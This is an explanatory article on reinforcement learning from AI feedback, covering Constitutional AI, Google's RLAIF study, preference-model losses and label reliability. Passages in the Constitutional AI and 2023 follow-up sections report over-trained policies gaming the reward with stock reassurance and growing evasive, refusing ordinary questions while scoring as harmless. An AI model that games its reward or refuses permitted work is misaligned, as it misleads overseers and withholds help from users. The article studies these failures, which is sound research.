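# Separate feedback models in reinforcement learning, and the reliability of AI preference labels

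## How AI preference labels become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using another model's judgments of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. It is adapted from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and differs only in that a model, rather than a person, makes these judgments. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the name.

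Both methods are used for tasks whose goal nobody can write down as a formula, such as writing a letter of condolence. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem and reward the model accordingly, but it cannot check a letter that way. A reader comparing two drafts, however, can usually say which is better. Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that people find it easier to choose between answers than to write good ones. Developers therefore collect comparisons.

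In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he still updates, Lambert (2025) puts the 2026 price of a human preference comparison at about a dollar or more, and that of an AI comparison at less than a cent. He calls RLAIF a default method in the research literature, but adds that companies still pay for human data and often regard it as a major advantage over their rivals.

### From two answers to a score

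The language model being trained is called the policy. Before preference training begins, it has already learned from examples of good answers to follow instructions. The policy, or an earlier version of it, generates two answers to each prompt in a large collection. The answers differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random.

A second model then compares the two answers. Any language model that evaluates answers is a judge, and a judge whose verdicts are used in training is a feedback model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study by Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), describes a typical prompt for a feedback model. The prompt starts with instructions, which may be a single question or detailed guidance like that given to human annotators. A few worked examples may follow. The prompt then gives the text and the two candidate answers, and ends with "Preferred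 Response=". A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so the researchers read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescale them to sum to one. The result is a preference label, a record of which answer is better. A label that keeps the probabilities, such as 0.69 for the first answer, is a soft label, and one that records only the preferred answer is a hard label.

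Labels alone are not enough for reinforcement learning, because they cover only the pairs the judge has seen, while the policy keeps producing new text. Developers therefore train a preference model (also called a reward model) on the labels. It takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a number. Lee and colleagues describe this step as a form of distillation, in which a model that takes little compute to run learns to imitate the judgments of one that takes much more. The 

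judge is not used in the rest of the training.

In the last stage the policy generates an answer, the preference model scores the finished text, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to itself this process goes wrong, because the score is only a stand-in for quality and the policy can drift into odd text that happens to score well. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the version that Lee and colleagues used, the policy maximises, on average over prompts and answers,

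(1 − β) × score − β × distance from the starting model

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and β was 0.05. The penalty also helps with a second difficulty. The preference model learned from answers by the early policy, and its scores grow less dependable as the policy's writing changes.

Some methods skip training a preference model. Direct Preference Optimization trains the policy directly on the labels, and in direct scoring the judge rates each new answer during reinforcement learning.

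### What "separate" can mean

One model may be used at several points in this pipeline. The policy's starting version commonly generates the pairs. Bai and colleagues did this so that the preference model would train on the kind of text it would have to score, at least early in reinforcement learning. Developers usually build the preference model from the same instruction-following model, with a new output layer that produces a number.

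It is more contested whether the judge should also be related to the policy, and a judge can be separate in several senses. In the main experiment by Lee and colleagues, the judge was PaLM 2 Large, while the policy and the preference model both began as PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The judge and policy had different weights and very different sizes, but they came from the same model family and so may well have shared training data and blind spots. In another run, both were Extra-Small models that differed only in training history. The judge had general instruction training, and the policy had further training on summaries of Reddit posts. In a third, the judge and the starting policy were the same saved copy, and they differed after the first update because training changed only the policy. A judge from another company's model family would be separate in all these senses.

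A general model can serve as the separate judge. Researchers have released several models built only for evaluation, including Prometheus and Auto-J, but Lambert finds little evidence of their use in documented training recipes. He thinks the leading general models already get extensive training as judges, so most developers do not need to train their own.

### The preference-model loss

A preference model has to turn comparisons into scores, and almost every version does so with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of contests that also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives each competitor a hidden strength and takes the chance that A beats B to be A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of an answer is e^r, where r is its score, then

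P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 7 is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

Training then minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model's prediction fits the label badly. For a hard label the loss is

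−log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

and for a soft label that gives answer A the probability q, it is the cross-entropy

−q log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) log σ(r_B − r_A)

This loss equals the hard-label loss when q = 1. When q = 0.5, it treats the pair as a tie and matches, apart from a factor of two, Murphy's rule for pairs that human raters call a draw.

Suppose a judge returns log-probabilities of −1.2 for answer (A) and −2.0 for answer (B). The probabilities are e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.301 and e^(−2.0) ≈ 0.135. They fall short of one because the judge leaves some probability for other continuations. Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.69 and 0.31, and this is the soft label. Natural logarithms give the following losses at various score gaps:

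| Score gap, r_A − r_B | Loss, soft label 0.69 | Loss, hard label (A) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.92 | 1.17 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

The soft-label loss is lowest at a gap of 0.8. Its slope at any gap is σ(gap) − q, which is zero exactly when the preference model's predicted probability equals the label. The 0.8 gap is also the difference between the two log-probabilities, −1.2 − (−2.0), since the rescaling cancels out. The hard-label loss has no lowest point, because it keeps falling as the gap widens, however slight the judge's original lean towards (A). In practice, one set of weights has to fit many thousands of pairs, so no pair settles at its ideal gap, but each still pushes its gap in the direction implied by the table.

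Bai and colleagues found that soft labels led to much better results than hard ones, and they suspected that good calibration was the cause. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the verdicts to which it gives 70 percent probability are right. If a judge is poorly calibrated, its soft labels look more precise than they are. Judges now commonly write out their reasoning before they choose, and the reasoning usually settles on one answer, so the probability read off afterwards is close to 0 or 1 and the soft label is almost the same as a hard one. Developers can have the judge reason several times and average the results, so that four verdicts out of five for (A) become a label of roughly 0.8. The evidence that averaging helps is mixed. Bai and colleagues gained a little accuracy by averaging five samples, but Lee and colleagues found that averaging made their labels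 match human ones less often.

The Bradley-Terry model has limits of its own, and *Jackpot!*, a paper on voting theory and alignment, mentions *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025)

[Correction: please delete the unfinished sentence above. The paragraph should read as follows.]

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) cites a line of work on problems with the Bradley-Terry model. One limit follows from the model's formula, which gives each answer a single score, so preferences have to line up in order. If A beats B with probability 0.69 and B beats C with probability 0.69, the model must predict that A beats C with probability 0.83. If a judge favours A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores can fit its labels.

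### Agreement, consistency and correctness

Researchers usually test AI labels by measuring human agreement, the share of pairs on which the AI label matches the human one. Lee and colleagues call this AI labeler alignment. They first convert each soft label into a hard one, so 0.51 and 0.99 for the same answer count the same. Guessing would score 50 percent on a balanced set of pairs, so some studies use measures that correct for chance.

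Lee and colleagues' best judge agreed with human labels on 78 percent of summary pairs, while earlier research had put agreement between humans on the same dataset at 73 to 77 percent. They tested only on pairs where the human annotator had expressed high confidence, which are probably easier, so the result is weaker evidence of human-level judgement than it seems. Human disagreement also limits how high a judge can score. If each pair has one right answer and two annotators err independently, 75 percent agreement between them implies that each is right about 85 percent of the time, so a flawless judge would match only about 85 percent of their labels.

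A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict each time it compares the same pair of answers. Measuring consistency requires no human labels or known right answers, which makes it easy to measure but also easy to overrate. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, but if the longer answer is better in 60 percent of pairs, the judge is wrong about the other 40 percent every time.

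A judge is correct when it picks the answer that really is better. Testing this requires an oracle label, a verdict that the tester treats as correct. For a mathematics problem, the known solution can supply the label. For a summary or a piece of advice, testers often use human verdicts and treat agreement with them as correctness, but a judge can match human verdicts and still be wrong. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant became evasive, which its developers did not want. A judge that copied those crowdworkers would have scored high on human agreement and repeated their mistake.

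### Random and systematic error

Random errors have no pattern, so collecting more labels reduces their effect. If a judge errs on 30 percent of verdicts, independently each time, a majority vote over five verdicts errs about 16 percent of the time, and a vote over 25 errs less than 2 percent of the time. The preference model similarly averages out random errors across pairs. Suppose response A should be preferred to response B with probability 0.9, and a fifth of all labels flip at random. The labels then favour A with probability 0.74, so the gap between the two scores shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.0, but A still scores higher.

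Systematic errors go in the same direction each time, so collecting more labels does not cancel them out. A million labels from the judge that favours length are still wrong on 40 percent of pairs. The preference model cannot distinguish length from quality, so it learns to reward length, and more data only increases its confidence in this error. Asking the same judge repeatedly does not help either, because its verdicts share the same bias. A panel of judges helps only to the extent that its members make different errors.

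Lambert offers the rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. The rule is useful for deciding where to look for problems, though human labels can also be biased, as the evasive assistant shows. It implies that consistent AI labels aren't necessarily sound, since a judge with a systematic fault will make the same errors consistently.

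## Constitutional AI and its independent feedback model

Bai and colleagues developed Constitutional AI partly to fix the evasiveness of Anthropic's earlier assistant. Changing its behaviour with human feedback would have meant collecting new labels, so they instead wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply it. People still supplied the helpfulness labels, but all the harm labels came from what the paper describes as "an independent model, called the feedback model", typically a pretrained one. A pretrained model has been trained on a large body of documents to predict text, but has not been trained further to follow instructions or please users.

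To train the policy, the researchers began with an assistant they had trained by RLHF for helpfulness alone, so it was willing to answer harmful requests. They gave it red-team prompts, which are designed to provoke harmful replies, then asked it to criticise its own reply against a principle and rewrite it. They did this four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten replies and ordinary helpful answers. This fine-tuned model became the starting policy, and it also wrote the pairs of answers that the feedback model compared.

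All these models came from Anthropic's own series, so the feedback model was independent only in the sense that it lacked the policy's later training. Elsewhere, the same paper says that "the language model itself" generates the labels and calls the whole method self-improvement. Both descriptions are fair, since the first refers to the particular copy that judges and the second to its model family.

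### The labelling prompt

The feedback model received each comparison as a multiple-choice question, laid out like this:

```
Consider the following conversation between a human and an assistant:
[the conversation so far]
[one principle, chosen at random]
Options:
(A) [one answer]
(B) [the other answer]
The answer is:
```

The researchers wrote 16 principles for this stage, many of them overlapping, and drew one for the judge to apply in each comparison. One principle is to choose the less harmful answer, preferring what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to say. Another is to choose the answer closest to what someone like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say. A few also include a warning against preachy or accusatory answers. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the wording in a fairly ad hoc way.

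The researchers placed several worked examples above the question, in the same layout. Each had a conversation and a pair of answers written in advance, along with its own randomly drawn principle. A pretrained model only continues text, so the examples help show that a letter should come next. The researchers then turned the probabilities of (A) and (B) into a soft label.

Drawing a principle at random for each label makes errors caused by wording less systematic. If every label depended on the same principle, any quirk in its wording would push all the labels the same way. With 16 principles, each quirk affects about one label in 16, and the preference model learns something closer to the average of the principles. Bai and colleagues found that this made the preference model's behaviour notably more robust, though they give no figures. Random drawing cannot remove a fault that the judge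 shows under every wording.

The labelling produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, one for each red-team prompt. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a model wrote the other 140,335. The researchers trained one preference model on these comparisons and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people, so AI labels made up about 57 percent of its data. During reinforcement learning, the preference model also scored answers to more than 965,000 additional model-written prompts, for which neither the feedback model nor any person had compared answers.

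Bai and colleagues do not discuss whether the order of the two answers affected the feedback model's choices, and they describe no swap test, in which the model judges the same pair again with the answers reversed. Their design somewhat limits the effect of any bias towards one position. Both answers came from the same model, so neither position held better answers on average, and a bias towards (B) would have added noise to the labels without favouring any particular style. However, the worked examples may have encouraged such a bias. In the set used for labelling with written reasoning, (B) is the better answer in four of the six examples.

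### Accuracy and calibration

Before using a model for the labelling, the researchers tested whether models could do it. They used 438 conversations, each ending in two alternative replies that Anthropic staff had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Earlier work supplied 221 of these, and models could already pick the better reply in well over 90 percent of them. The researchers therefore wrote 217 harder conversations, mostly about subtle harms, including cases where a harmless and helpful reply should rank above an evasive one.

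They compared two ways of judging. Preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels gave each reply a score, and the reply with the higher score won. Pretrained models and helpful RLHF models answered the same comparisons as multiple-choice questions. The larger models judged better, and written reasoning improved their accuracy significantly. The authors concluded that judges with more than 52 billion parameters, the largest size they tested, would be competitive with preference models trained on human feedback. (Parameters are the adjustable weights of a model, and their number is the usual measure of its size.)

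This was an extrapolation from a fairly small test of 438 questions, which at 80 percent accuracy has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points. The oracle labels were the researchers' own rankings of conversations they had written, so a high score shows that a judge agrees with them on clear-cut cases. In training, the judge had to compare two answers by the same model to the same prompt, and such answers are often much more alike than the conversations in the test.

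The researchers expected the feedback model's probabilities to be fairly well calibrated because it was answering multiple-choice questions, a format in which earlier Anthropic research had found good calibration. They tested the 52-billion-parameter judge on their helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness questions and found its probabilities reasonably well calibrated. This result supports using the probabilities as soft labels. Their calibration is less certain on the 182,831 training pairs, which had no human verdicts to check against.

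### Clamping the reasoned labels

In a variant of the method, the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. The researchers replaced the pretrained model with a helpful RLHF model, which typically wrote better reasoning, and rephrased the question as a conversation containing the instruction "Let's think step-by-step". The resulting probabilities were close to 0 or 1, as is usual with written reasoning, and no longer well calibrated.

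The researchers responded by clamping the labels. They raised any probability below 0.40 to 0.40 and lowered any above 0.60 to 0.60. This narrowed the score gaps that the labels called for, because the loss for a soft label q is lowest at a gap of

r_A − r_B = ln(q / (1 − q))

| Label for answer A | Score gap at lowest loss | Same gap in Elo points | Push when scores are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
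| 0.99 | 4.6 | 798 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 241 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 70 | 0.10 |

In Elo ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The last column gives the size of the loss's slope at a gap of zero, which determines how strongly a label pushes two equal scores apart. At that point, a label of 0.60 pushes about a fifth as hard as a label of 0.99. The 0.60 label widens the gap up to 0.41 and narrows any larger gap, whereas the 0.99 label widens it up to 4.6.

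Clamping turned nearly all the reasoned labels into one of two values, 0.40 or 0.60, because they lay outside those limits. The preference model could still learn which answer the judge preferred, but not how confident the judge was. On average, the loss is the same as if the researchers had used hard labels and flipped 40 percent of them at random.

Clamping at 20 and 80 percent improved the results slightly, and clamping at 40 and 60 percent improved them further, so the main results use the tighter limits. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* presents these findings as qualitative impressions, without measurements. It does the same for its preference for soft labels over hard ones when the judge wrote no reasoning.

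The tighter limits may have helped because smaller score gaps gave the policy less reward for exaggerating whatever the winning answers had in common, though Bai and colleagues do not test this. Better calibration probably does not explain the gain. The judge's performance on the test questions suggests that its reasoned verdicts were right much more than 60 percent of the time, and if so, a label of 0.60 understates its reliability.

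### Results and over-training

Crowdworkers who talked with the finished models judged those trained on AI labels to be less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained on human labels for harm. The researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were harmless. The human labels were collected earlier, without this instruction, and the researchers think those labels probably rewarded evasiveness. The models trained on them were therefore tested against a different standard from the one they had learned, which favoured the AI labels and may explain some of the difference.

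When the researchers trained the new policies for too long, the policies became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy clearly rejected the idea, then assured the user of their worth and offered to listen. The researchers call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here, kind phrases that had helped answers win some comparisons became a way to score well on almost any prompt.

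A separate feedback model did not prevent this, because the policy was learning to score well with the preference model. The researchers tried to fix it by changing the labels. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, and they credited the mixture of principles and the softer labels with more varied and better responses.

### Why use a separate pretrained judge?

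Bai and colleagues do not directly argue for using a judge that is both separate and only pretrained. Their comment about calibration comes closest, but it supports trusting probabilities from multiple-choice questions and would also apply to other models that answer such questions well. Readers can infer other advantages from the design.

One benefit of a separate feedback model is a fixed standard. If a policy judged its own answers throughout training, every update would change the judge as well. If the policy came to favor flattery, for example, both its answers and its grading could shift, and no one could detect the change from the labels alone. In the 2022 design, however, the feedback model produced all its labels before reinforcement learning began, so a saved copy of the starting policy would have been just as fixed. A separate judge would matter more in the repeated training that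 "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" suggests for the future, in which new AI labels keep the preference model up to date as the policy's answers change.

A pretrained judge also lacks the biases that the policy acquired in later training. The starting policy had learned from several hundred thousand rewritten replies and might have favoured answers in that style whatever their merits. The pretrained judge still had biases from its pretraining text, and the policy probably shared many of them because it started as a pretrained model from the same series.

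Preference training may also damage calibration, since it rewards a model for text that scores well rather than for accurate probabilities. If so, a pretrained model would be the better judge when the labels are probabilities, but this advantage disappears once written reasoning pushes the probabilities close to 0 or 1.

The researchers switched to a helpful RLHF model as the judge for written reasoning, which suggests that they did not consider an untuned judge essential. That model had learned to help even with harmful requests. A model of the same kind had also written the replies used to train the starting policy, so the judge and the policy were more closely related in this variant. The resulting policy seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained without written reasoning. Because the researchers also changed the reasoning and the treatment of the labels,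 the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the choice of judge.

Bai and colleagues report no controlled comparison between a separate judge and the policy judging its own answers. Their 438-question test covers pretrained models and helpful RLHF models but not the starting policy. To isolate the effect of the judge, they would have had to label the same pairs with each judge, train a policy on each set of labels and keep everything else the same. Lee and colleagues later came closer to such a comparison.

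### The 2023 follow-up

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked how much the wording of the constitution matters. They wanted to discourage five traits in a model's statements: desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having its own identity. They wrote four principles for each trait, and nine general principles that were variations on choosing the answer that was best for humanity.

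The feedback model was again a pretrained model without fine-tuning, this time with 175 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, it was about 27 times the size of the model that wrote the answers, which had 6.4 billion parameters and had been partly trained by RLHF to be helpful. The later policy was a third model, also with 175 billion parameters.

The researchers chose a small model to write the answers because of an experiment. They kept the judge, prompts and principles the same and generated answers with models of 6.4, 22 and 175 billion parameters. The preference model trained on the smallest model's answers consistently did best at recognising the unwanted traits. Kundu and colleagues tentatively suggest that two answers from a small model tend to differ in meaning, while two from a large model may make the same point in different words. When the meanings are similar, the judge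 may choose by structure, and the preference model then learns a pattern unrelated to the trait. If this explanation is right, a good judge can still produce poor labels when the answers are too similar, which is a reason for caution about accuracy measured on hand-written pairs.

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* compared two preference models trained on the same prompts and answers. The feedback model labelled the answers under specific principles for one and general principles for the other. On some traits, the general principles did nearly as well as the specific ones. They did worst on insistence on identity, where the preference model trained with them chose the harmless answer only about 60 percent of the time. Another preference model, trained with the general principles on a broader set of prompts, detected ordinary harmful replies better than a model of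 the same size trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper describes this result as surprising.

These experiments show that both the principles and the writer of the answers affect the labels. The judge was the same pretrained model in each comparison, so the experiments do not show whether another judge would have done better or worse.

Over-training appeared again in a policy whose preference model had learned from 97,706 AI comparisons and no human data. The policy performed best after about 250 training steps and then grew evasive. Asked to choose between immortality and limitless power, it picked immortality at the start of training and after 100 steps, but after 250 steps it replied that it could not answer questions about preferences. Crowdworkers found it less and less helpful, but a separate model trained to predict harmfulness rated it the most harmless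 of the three policies in the experiment, since a refusal contains little that could do harm. A second policy, whose preference model had also learned from an equal number of human helpfulness comparisons, avoided the problem. Kundu and colleagues suspect that the lack of helpfulness data was the main cause.

"Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI" also describes a potentially huge problem with very general principles. When the judge is instructed to choose what is best for humanity, its interpretation of that phrase depends in some complex way on its pretraining data. The paper predicts that this interpretation will reflect a particular culture and vary with language and era. A shorter constitution therefore gives the judge's pretraining more influence over the labels, and keeping the judge separate from the policy does not reduce that influence.

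### Anthropic's use of AI feedback in 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, its family of AI models. The company says the document grew out of techniques it has used since 2023, when it began training Claude with Constitutional AI, and that its approach has "evolved significantly" since then. The earlier constitution listed separate principles, whereas the new one explains why Anthropic wants Claude to have certain values, in the hope that Claude will apply them sensibly in unfamiliar situations.

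Claude now does part of the work that the pretrained feedback model did in 2022. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including "rankings of possible responses", and the company can use these data to train future versions. The model that ranks the responses has already been trained extensively in how to behave, and it comes from the same line as the model trained on its rankings. The two models have separate weights, but the first model's tendencies could pass to the second through the rankings. Anthropic does not specify in its announcement which version of Claude ranks responses for which successor, or how much the rankings count in training.

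Claude models also contributed to the standard itself. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors.

Anthropic also still uses human preference labels. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the tasks of the crowdworkers who help to improve the company's models.

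## Google's test of larger, equal-sized and identical evaluators

Lee and colleagues compared a separate judge with one closely related to the policy, a comparison Bai and colleagues never made. Google released the study in 2023, and a revised version appeared in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Lee's team trained some policies on labels from a much larger judge and one on labels from a judge the same size as the policy. In another run, a copy of the starting policy supplied the scores. Human raters then compared the results.

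### Design

All the models came from Google's PaLM 2 family. The main judge was the Large model, and the policies and preference models were Extra-Small. The judges had been trained to follow instructions, but without reinforcement learning.

There were three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and replying harmlessly. For summaries, the researchers used 92,000 pairs that OpenAI had released with human labels. For each kind of dialogue, they used more than 40,000 pairs from Anthropic. They trained one preference model on the human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs, so the two policies differed in little except who had judged the answers. (For summaries, the two preference models also started from different checkpoints, or saved copies of a model, because each learned better from a different one.)

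The supervised baseline was the policy before reinforcement learning. Raters ranked several policies' answers to the same prompt, without ties. Three raters ranked each of about 2,000 sets of answers. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred one policy's answer to another's, so 50 percent means they preferred each equally often. For harmlessness, raters marked each answer on its own as harmful or harmless.

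The researchers also used AI judgement to help select the policies trained on human feedback. To choose the final version of each policy, they took four promising checkpoints, had a language model estimate how often each would beat the baseline, and read about a dozen examples themselves.

### The larger judge

| Comparison | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: large judge against baseline | 71% | 59% |
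| Summaries: human labels against baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: large judge against human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Summaries: equal-sized judge against baseline | 68% | 59% |
| Summaries: direct scoring against baseline | 74% | 65% |
| Helpfulness: large judge against baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: human labels against baseline | 64% | 61% |

Raters saw no significant difference on summaries and helpfulness between policies trained on AI labels and those trained on human labels. The policy trained on AI labels did better on harmlessness. Raters marked 88 percent of its replies harmless, compared with 76 percent for the policy trained on human labels and 64 percent for the baseline. This measure doesn't account for whether a reply is useful, so a policy that refused every request could score 100 percent.

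The length correction matters most for summaries. Raters tend to favour longer answers, and the policy trained on AI labels wrote summaries averaging 164 characters, against 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts a summary's chance of winning from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. This removed more than half of the lead over the baseline, both for the policy trained on human labels and for the one trained on AI labels. They note that the method is imperfect because it assumes the regression captures how length affects preference.

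The researchers also read the summaries side by side. The policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age the post never gave, while the one trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences. A blind rating of 70 examples found no significant difference in quality.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues suggested in the 2023 version of *RLAIF* that the method could reach "human-level performance". The 2024 version makes the narrower claim that it can perform on a par with human feedback. The experiment supports the narrower claim, because it compares two ways of training a small model and doesn't compare that model's summaries with the best that people could write.

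### The equal-sized judge

The researchers repeated the summarization experiment with an Extra-Small judge. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent with the Large judge. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and after the length correction both figures were 59 percent.

The p-value of 0.07 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to a six-point advantage for the Large judge, so it does not show that the judges were equally good. The test also accounts only for chance in the sampled posts and ratings, and another training run might have given a different gap. Even so, training with the equal-sized judge clearly produced a better policy than the baseline.

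This judge and the starting policy still differed in training, because only the policy had learned from Reddit summaries. For helpful dialogue, the researchers skipped task-specific training and used the instruction-tuned model itself as the starting policy, which let them test a judge identical to it.

### Direct scoring by the same checkpoint

In that test, Lee and colleagues had the judge score each new answer during reinforcement learning, a procedure they call direct RLAIF. The judge labelled no pairs, and they trained no preference model. The prompt describes the judge as an expert rater, defines a score of 1 as useless and dishonest and 10 as perfectly helpful and honest, and then gives the conversation and one reply.

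The researchers read the probability that the judge assigns to each score from 1 to 10, rescale the ten probabilities to sum to one, and take the weighted average:

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

They then convert s to a number between −1 and 1, which serves as the reward. Suppose the judge assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to scores of 6, 7 and 8 for one reply, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for another. The most likely score is 7 for both, so a judge that printed only its top choice would score them equally. The weighted averages are 7.1 and 7.3, and the policy can learn from the difference.

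Direct scoring also avoids the problem of a preference model going out of date as the policy's writing changes. In this study the preference models were mismatched with the policy from the start, because the labelled pairs came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's datasets rather than from the PaLM 2 policy. Developers can keep collecting new answers and retraining the preference model, but this takes time. Direct scoring avoids this retraining, but the judge must run on every answer the policy generates, so the researchers used only the Extra-Small judge to save computation. The judge can still make mistakes about unfamiliar text.

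On helpful dialogue, raters preferred the policy trained this way to the baseline 66 percent of the time. The researchers call the result strict self-improvement because the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint. The judge stayed frozen while the policy changed, whereas in repeated self-training the judge changes too.

A model can improve by training on its own scores if it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. It produces many answers of varying quality, and training makes the ones it rates highly more likely. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, uses the summarisation work as an example and states that self-improvement depends on good behaviour being easier to verify than to generate.

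Lee and colleagues point out in their conference slides that the 66 percent figure was slightly above the 63 percent for the Large judge with a preference model. This does not show that the identical judge was better, because the two runs also differed in how the judge's feedback reached the policy. The researchers also do not report a length-corrected figure for the identical judge.

The summary runs allow a cleaner comparison because direct scoring and the equal-sized run used the same judge and starting policy. Raters preferred the policy trained by direct scoring to the one from the equal-sized run 60 percent of the time, or 56 percent after the length correction. In this experiment, removing the preference model apparently helped more than enlarging the judge did. The researchers did not try direct scoring with the Large judge, so it is unclear whether the two gains would add up.

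### How size and prompting affected the labels

The Large judge's labels matched human labels on 78.0 percent of summary pairs, the Small judge's on 73.8 percent and the Extra-Small judge's on 62.7 percent. Part of the gap may come from the order of the summaries, which affected the smaller judges more. Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results to reduce this effect.

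The 78 percent is slightly above the 73 to 77 percent agreement between human annotators, but it covers only pairs where the annotator was confident.

The researchers also tried several prompts with the Large judge. The short prompt essentially asks which answer is better. The detailed prompt for summaries defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
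|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, with two worked examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short, with written reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with written reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

The best prompt for each task beat the short one by less than three points. Each figure is based on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs and has a margin of error of about one and a half points, so many of the differences in the table could be due to chance. Written reasoning helped on all three tasks with the short prompt, but did little for dialogue with the detailed prompt.

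Worked examples helped only on harmlessness. On summaries, adding eight examples to the detailed prompt reduced agreement to 69.8 percent. To check whether they had chosen bad examples, the researchers ran the short prompt ten times, each with one randomly chosen example. The best run only equalled the result without examples. They suspect that the judge could already do the task and that the examples interfered.

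Repeated sampling lowered agreement too. The judge wrote 16 explanations for each pair, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities. Agreement fell from 78.0 percent with a single explanation, written with no randomness, to 76.2 percent with 16 at a low temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words) and 72.8 percent at the highest temperature they tried. Four samples gave nearly the same agreement as 16, which suggests that agreement fell because the reasoning was more random, not because the probabilities were averaged.

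### A more accurate preference model and a worse policy

Better labels should produce a better policy. To test this, the researchers trained two policies on summary labels from the Large judge, one on labels obtained with the short prompt and the other on labels obtained with the detailed prompt and written reasoning. Raters preferred the second policy 59 percent of the time, or 55 percent after the length correction.

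So the labels that agreed more with people gave the better policy but the less accurate preference model. On a separate set of human labels, the preference model trained on detailed-prompt labels was right 74.2 percent of the time, compared with 77.9 percent for the one trained on short-prompt labels.

| Source of summary labels | Human agreement of labels | Accuracy of preference model | Policy's win rate over baseline |
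|---|---|---|---|
| Large judge, short prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% |
| Large judge, detailed prompt with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% |
| Extra-Small judge, detailed prompt with reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% |
| Human annotators | – | 79.3% | 73% |

The win rates come from different comparisons and can vary even with the same judge and prompt. The judge and prompt in the table's second row gave a win rate of 71 percent in the main experiment, a difference of four points from the figure in that row. That is larger than the gap between the Large and Extra-Small judges. Lee and colleagues caution that two policies are too few to establish how label quality affects the final result.

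Other results in the study also show that a more accurate preference model doesn't always produce a better policy. For helpful dialogue, the preference model trained on human labels was right 76.0 percent of the time and the one trained on AI labels 67.8 percent, yet raters liked the resulting policies about equally. The accuracy test favors the model trained on human labels, because the held-out labels came from the same source as its training labels. The researchers concluded that the way to judge a preference model is to train a policy with it and ask people about the policy's answers.

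The 62.7 percent agreement rate may also understate how useful the Extra-Small judge's labels were. It counts a verdict of 0.51 for the wrong answer as a full error, but a soft label that close to a tie has little effect on the preference model, which can learn mainly from the clearer verdicts.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a more general explanation. Accuracy depends only on how a preference model ranks answers, but training a policy also requires clearly different scores for the answers it is likely to write. They measure this spread as reward variance, the average squared distance of those scores from their mean. If the variance is low, the scores provide little signal for training, even if the ranking is correct.

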